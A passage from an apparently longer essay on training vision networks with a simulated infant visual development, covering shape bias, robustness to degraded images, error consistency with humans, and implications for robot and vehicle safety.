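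Some evidence suggests that a stock of movements can serve a new task. Cully and colleagues built the arm's map without a target, favouring postures in which all the joints bend by similar amounts. They later gave the arm a bin to reach, and the map still worked with most kinds of damage. In simulation, the six-legged robot's map also carried over from flat ground to slopes. With a leg missing, the robot found gaits faster than 0.2 m/s within 15 tests on slopes of up to 10 degrees, and did worse on steeper ones.

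This answers part of the objection. The arm could work toward a new goal because a person had defined success as distance from the bin and an external camera measured it. The method had no way to detect that the goal had changed, or that the arm should stop if someone put a hand in the bin.

Adapting to damage is harder when a legged robot has a second task. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that when a legged robot carries an arm, a failed leg motor also disturbs the arm's work, so methods that only keep the robot walking are hard to apply directly. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review, describes a related problem with controllers that infer the robot's condition from recent movement. These controllers can combine the load of a carried object and a fault in the robot into one estimate, which hurts performance under heavy loads. The two call for different responses, since putting the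 object down removes the load but doesn't fix a fault.

Separate estimates of joint range and trunk mass, such as Li and colleagues', should make it easier to tell a stiff leg from a heavy load. They still wouldn't show what the robot is carrying.

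## Image recognition trained on an infant's visual development

A newborn sees a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and its eyesight improves over months and years. Bongard's simulated robots learned faster when their bodies grew during training. Some vision researchers similarly think image-recognition networks would fail less abruptly if their training pictures started poor and gradually improved.

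### Why poor early eyesight might help

The idea comes from children born blind with cataracts who had surgery only later in childhood. They can read an eye chart better immediately afterwards, but they have lasting difficulty recognising faces, according to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018). The neuroscientist Pawan Sinha suspected that good sight had come too suddenly. A baby who can't see eyelashes has to learn faces from the overall arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. A child who starts with fairly sharp vision can rely on details and may never learn to combine information across the whole face.

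These children also spent years without useful sight, which alone could explain the difficulty. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* notes that they differ from other children in both this deprivation and what they see after surgery. Researchers can separate these two factors in a neural network.

In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) trained networks on pictures of faces. The networks did best when blurred pictures came before sharp ones. They did poorly with the same pictures in reverse order, and worst with sharp pictures only. Blur enlarged the networks' receptive fields, the areas of a picture to which individual units respond, and these areas stayed large when sharp pictures followed. Sinha, who led the study, advised caution in treating such networks as stand-ins for human vision.

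The argument for blurring images early in training is that a network can use fine texture as a shortcut for recognizing objects. It can identify most cats by their fur, for example, and the blur hides the fur until the network has learned to use the cat's outline.

### A simulated childhood

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated more than blur. They collected measurements of three human visual abilities from birth to age 25, fitted a curve to each, and altered every training photograph to match the network's simulated age.

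The researchers blurred the photographs to match an infant's visual acuity. A newborn's eyesight is roughly 20/600, which means a newborn must be 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal sight can see from 600 feet. In an image 100 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur of 4 pixels, and 20/60 vision to a blur of 0.4 pixels.

Contrast sensitivity is the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. Any picture can be split into waves of light and dark, from broad to very fine. The researchers' program deletes the weakest waves and rebuilds the picture from the rest. In the version they tested most, the cut-off for nearly the whole childhood is

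cut-off = 0.0001 × strength of the picture's strongest wave × (1 − *C*),

where *C* is contrast sensitivity, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. The program therefore deletes the most at birth and nothing once *C* reaches 1.

The program reduces colour by mixing the photograph with a grey copy. If an infant's colour sensitivity is 30% of an adult's, the mixture is 30% colour and 70% grey.

The main network, a standard design called ResNet-50, learned to sort 1.5 million photographs into 565 categories by the object each showed. It went through the collection 300 times. Each pass counted as one, two or four months of life, so the network reached age 25 after 300, 150 or 75 passes.

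### A preference for shape

To find out what a network relies on, researchers show it pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Its shape bias is

shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90. Lu and colleagues' network with standard training scored 0.34 and named 63.0% of ordinary photographs correctly. With four months of childhood per pass, shape bias rose to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. With two months per pass, shape bias rose to 0.83, but accuracy was about four points lower than with standard training. The slowest childhood gave a shape bias of 0.90. (The versions also differ in their contrast settings.)

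The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gave 20 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 75 others would score 0.80 while getting the shape right only a fifth of the time.

Another test, which is harder to pass by luck, uses scenes such as a market or a forest whose overall layout forms the outline of an object, such as a cat or a teapot. The network trained with the slowest simulated visual development recognised the outline in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for standard training. A network trained on photographs repainted in random styles, an older way of raising shape bias, recognised it in only 14.3%, so a high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise shapes in other settings.

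Lu and colleagues also report that large general-purpose models did worse on this test, including GPT-4o at 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.2%. That comparison is weak because the published prompt was to choose one of 1,000 labels for the image, with no mention of a hidden shape, so labelling the scene arguably followed the instructions. Newer models may also do much better.

### How accuracy falls as pictures get worse

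Lu and colleagues then tested the two-months-per-pass network on photographs damaged in 16 ways, each at five strengths. At high strengths, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under faults such as pixelation and heavy compression.

The network trained on an infant's visual development loses less accuracy as images degrade. It starts about four points behind the standard network on clear photographs and finishes ahead on the most degraded ones. For example, if heavy snow reduced the standard network's accuracy to 15% and this network scored twice that, 30%, the standard network would have lost about 48 points and this one about 29.

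Lu and colleagues directly compare the networks with people across severity levels only for Gaussian blur, using earlier results from 20 people who identified objects and faces. As blur increased, the standard network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the developmentally trained network roughly followed the human curve. This is the result closest to graceful degradation, but the developmentally trained network had seen blurred images in training. It had not been trained on noise, rain or snow, so its gains there are better evidence that the training carries over to new conditions.

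The accuracy of Lohn's standard networks fell roughly linearly as Gaussian blur increased. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured blur in different steps.

The results for adversarial attacks are less reassuring, because the developmentally trained network is still brittle, though less so than the standard one. An adversarial attack adds tiny changes to a picture, calculated to make a particular network answer wrongly. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, the developmentally trained network was right 39% of the time and the standard one 11%. On a scale from 0 to 1, that attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The developmentally trained network was probably right about 59% of the time without the attack, so a change that nobody could see lowered its accuracy by around 20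 points.

Networks trained on adversarial images did well against closely related attacks. But under one kind of heavy noise they were about half as accurate as the developmentally trained network, and they took 4.6 times as long to train.

### Which part of the childhood matters

Blur, the starting point of the hypothesis, turned out to matter little for shape bias. Lu and colleagues trained further networks with only some of the three abilities developing:

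| What develops during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is large. Contrast development also contributed most to robustness, plausibly because strong, broad waves carry an object's outline, while many weak ones carry texture. Blur removes only the fine waves, so weak broad ones remain.

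Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a study in which toddlers identified objects from silhouettes about as well as from realistic pictures, and better than from blurred ones.

The order in which a network sees degraded pictures appears to affect its shape bias. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same degradations in random order, its shape bias was lower from a simulated age of about 20 months onward. Their standard network also had random blur, greying and brightness changes, which engineers already use to make networks more robust. They report the shuffled comparison only for shape bias, and they did not test the ages in reverse order.

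Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested both orders in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, using networks that learned without labels from videos of objects. The table shows errors on damaged pictures for networks whose training differed only in colour. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100.

| Colour during training | Error on damaged pictures |
|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |
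| Same pictures, shuffled | 87.3 |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour to grey | 94.1 |

Including greyed pictures in training accounted for 3.5 points of the 6.0-point improvement over full colour, and presenting them in the developmental order accounted for the other 2.5.

The network trained in the reversed order may have done poorly simply because it finished on the greyest pictures and lost some of its ability to use colour, rather than because it missed an infant-like start. Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of forgetting in the other direction in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*. When their networks moved from blurred to clear pictures, performance on blurred ones fell sharply.

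A further experiment by Cai and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They gave networks a simulated infancy for 30% of training and ordinary pictures for the remaining 70%, so the developmental and shuffled versions both finished on ordinary pictures. The training footage came from a camera worn on a young child's head. On damaged frames from that camera, errors were 5.0 to 19.9 points lower with the developmental order than with the shuffled one across all four network types. The shuffled versions did no better overall than standard training. This is the best evidence that order matters. But in the final 70%, the developmental version kept an extra objective that links neighbouring video frames, while the description of the shuffled version mentions only standard training. If the shuffled version lacked that objective, order explains only part of the gap.

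The gains did not extend to every test. One network's accuracy on silhouettes fell from 54.4% with standard training to 41.1% with the simulated infancy, although its shape bias rose slightly. Another network's accuracy on silhouettes rose from 51.1% to 62.2%. The silhouette test had only three categories, so guessing would get 33%. On damaged photographs from ImageNet, one of the four networks did no better with the simulated infancy than with standard training.

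Raj and colleagues started training with heavily blurred pictures, reduced the blur in stages, and cut errors on damaged pictures by up to 8.3% on one collection and 4.4% on another. To prevent forgetting, they kept mixing in pictures from the earlier, blurrier stages until the end of training. By their formula, about one picture in five was still blurred in the last stage on the smaller collection, so their method combines an infant-like progression from blurred to sharp pictures with ordinary random blur. People see a similar mixture. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* points out that adults still see blur whenever something is out of focus or at the edge of their vision.

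Training that imitates infancy, including its early blur, may also reproduce some of its limitations. Achille and others reported that blurred pictures early in training permanently lower a network's accuracy. Raj and colleagues dispute this, having found only a marginal loss on ordinary pictures, which they consider acceptable for the extra robustness. Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, found that a critical period, a stage when early experience has an outsized effect, emerged in small networks without anyone building it in. At the newborn stage, nothing about a toy's position could be recovered from what the network had learned, whereas a network trained directly on the same poor input captured 57% of the variation in position.

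### Compared with training on more data

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the developmentally trained networks had a higher shape bias than every other model, including some trained on far more pictures. The researchers conclude that robust vision depends on how a model learns and "not merely how much it learns". Their shape bias results support this well, but for damaged pictures they compared their networks only with standard and adversarially trained ones of similar size.

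More training data can also help a great deal with degraded images. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests, the larger, pretrained network was nearly three times as accurate on pixelated photographs as the standard one. Training that simulated visual development produced a similar gain, three- to fourfold, on faults of this type. The networks and pictures differed, so this comparison doesn't establish which method is better, and an engineer could probably use both.

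Scaling up neural networks has not removed their difficulty with shape. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports on a September 2026 study, led by Biyu He of New York University, that tested more than 200 networks. People were consistently better than the networks at recognising objects when only the overall shape was available.

The training objective may also matter. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) compared people and macaques with networks on moving objects whose appearance was disrupted but whose motion was intact. Most networks trained to recognise videos did poorly. Those trained to predict what comes next did much better, although none reproduced the way the macaque brain gradually combines motion with appearance. World action models, which also predict future images, were no more robust than other robot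 policies in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the advantage may not hold when a network has to choose movements.

### Whether networks and people fail on the same pictures

A person who supervises a network can anticipate its errors more easily if it finds the same pictures hard. The usual measure is error consistency, which Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, define as

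*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what observers with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. *κ* is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the network would fail on 20% of the pictures that the person gets wrong. It would fail on 32% of them with a *κ* of 0.15 and on 56% with a *κ* of 0.45, the ends of the range that *LAION-C* (2025) reports between people and models trained on web-scale image collections. People don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group parts of an image, pairs of people had an average *κ* of 0.489,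 ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures allow only a rough comparison between human-model agreement and agreement among people.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed popular benchmarks and found that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many reported differences between models could be due to chance. Even with 400 pictures, the uncertainty in *κ* spans about 0.2.

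Unequal accuracy also lowers *κ*. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the network 95%, and the person gets wrong every picture the network gets wrong. *κ* is only 0.35, even though this pattern of errors is nearly ideal for a supervisor. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low agreement reported between people and networks. It also found that models trained on richer data matched monkeys' brain responses less closely, so more data doesn't necessarily make a network more like a primate.

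*κ* also does not measure which wrong answer was given. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* reports that AI sometimes mistakes altered pictures for crossword puzzles. If an AI mistook an altered picture of a cat for a crossword and a person mistook it for a dog, their answers would count as agreement under *κ*, but few supervisors would have predicted the AI's answer.

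Lu and colleagues did not measure error consistency (*κ*), so it is unknown whether training a network to imitate infant visual development makes its mistakes easier for people to foresee. The network's higher shape bias is encouraging, but two observers can both rely on shape and still fail on different pictures. Testing this would take fairly little work, because earlier studies have already recorded people's answers to thousands of distorted photographs. The most informative pictures would be those that people get right about half the time, because by Klein and colleagues' analysis, *κ* does not depend on the network's accuracy for those pictures.

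### From recognising objects to acting safely

Better image classification does not prove that a system will act more safely. Waymo's car detected the floodwater and drove on, and its cars may have entered closed lanes partly because their software ranked other hazards higher. A better classifier would not correct either decision. Lu and colleagues' networks also had to name an object in every picture, so the tests don't show whether the networks could have detected that a picture was too poor to judge.

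A preference for shape could be a disadvantage on the road. Black ice, loose gravel and standing water have no characteristic outline, and a driver recognises them mostly by how the surface looks. A network that had learned to discount texture might miss them more often. Lu and colleagues tested only objects and faces, so this is a guess that a carmaker would need to check.

Better vision can also lead an operator to take more risks. Suppose a network recognises 30% of obstacles in heavy snow, so the operator keeps its cars parked. If an improved network recognises 60% and the operator sends the cars out, they will fail to recognise 40% of obstacles in conditions that previously kept them off the road.

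Robot arms would be a safer place to start. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) describes a simulated infant whose body and eyesight both change with age, so the tools for combining the two kinds of development exist. Nobody appears to have tested whether a robot policy trained this way fails more gradually. In Wang and colleagues' kitchen tests, strong blur reduced their policy's success to zero. Researchers could train the policy's vision network with and without simulated infant development and repeat those tests. They should also test with the camera turned, since learning to recognise a cup by its outline wouldn't necessarily teach the arm where to reach when the view changes.
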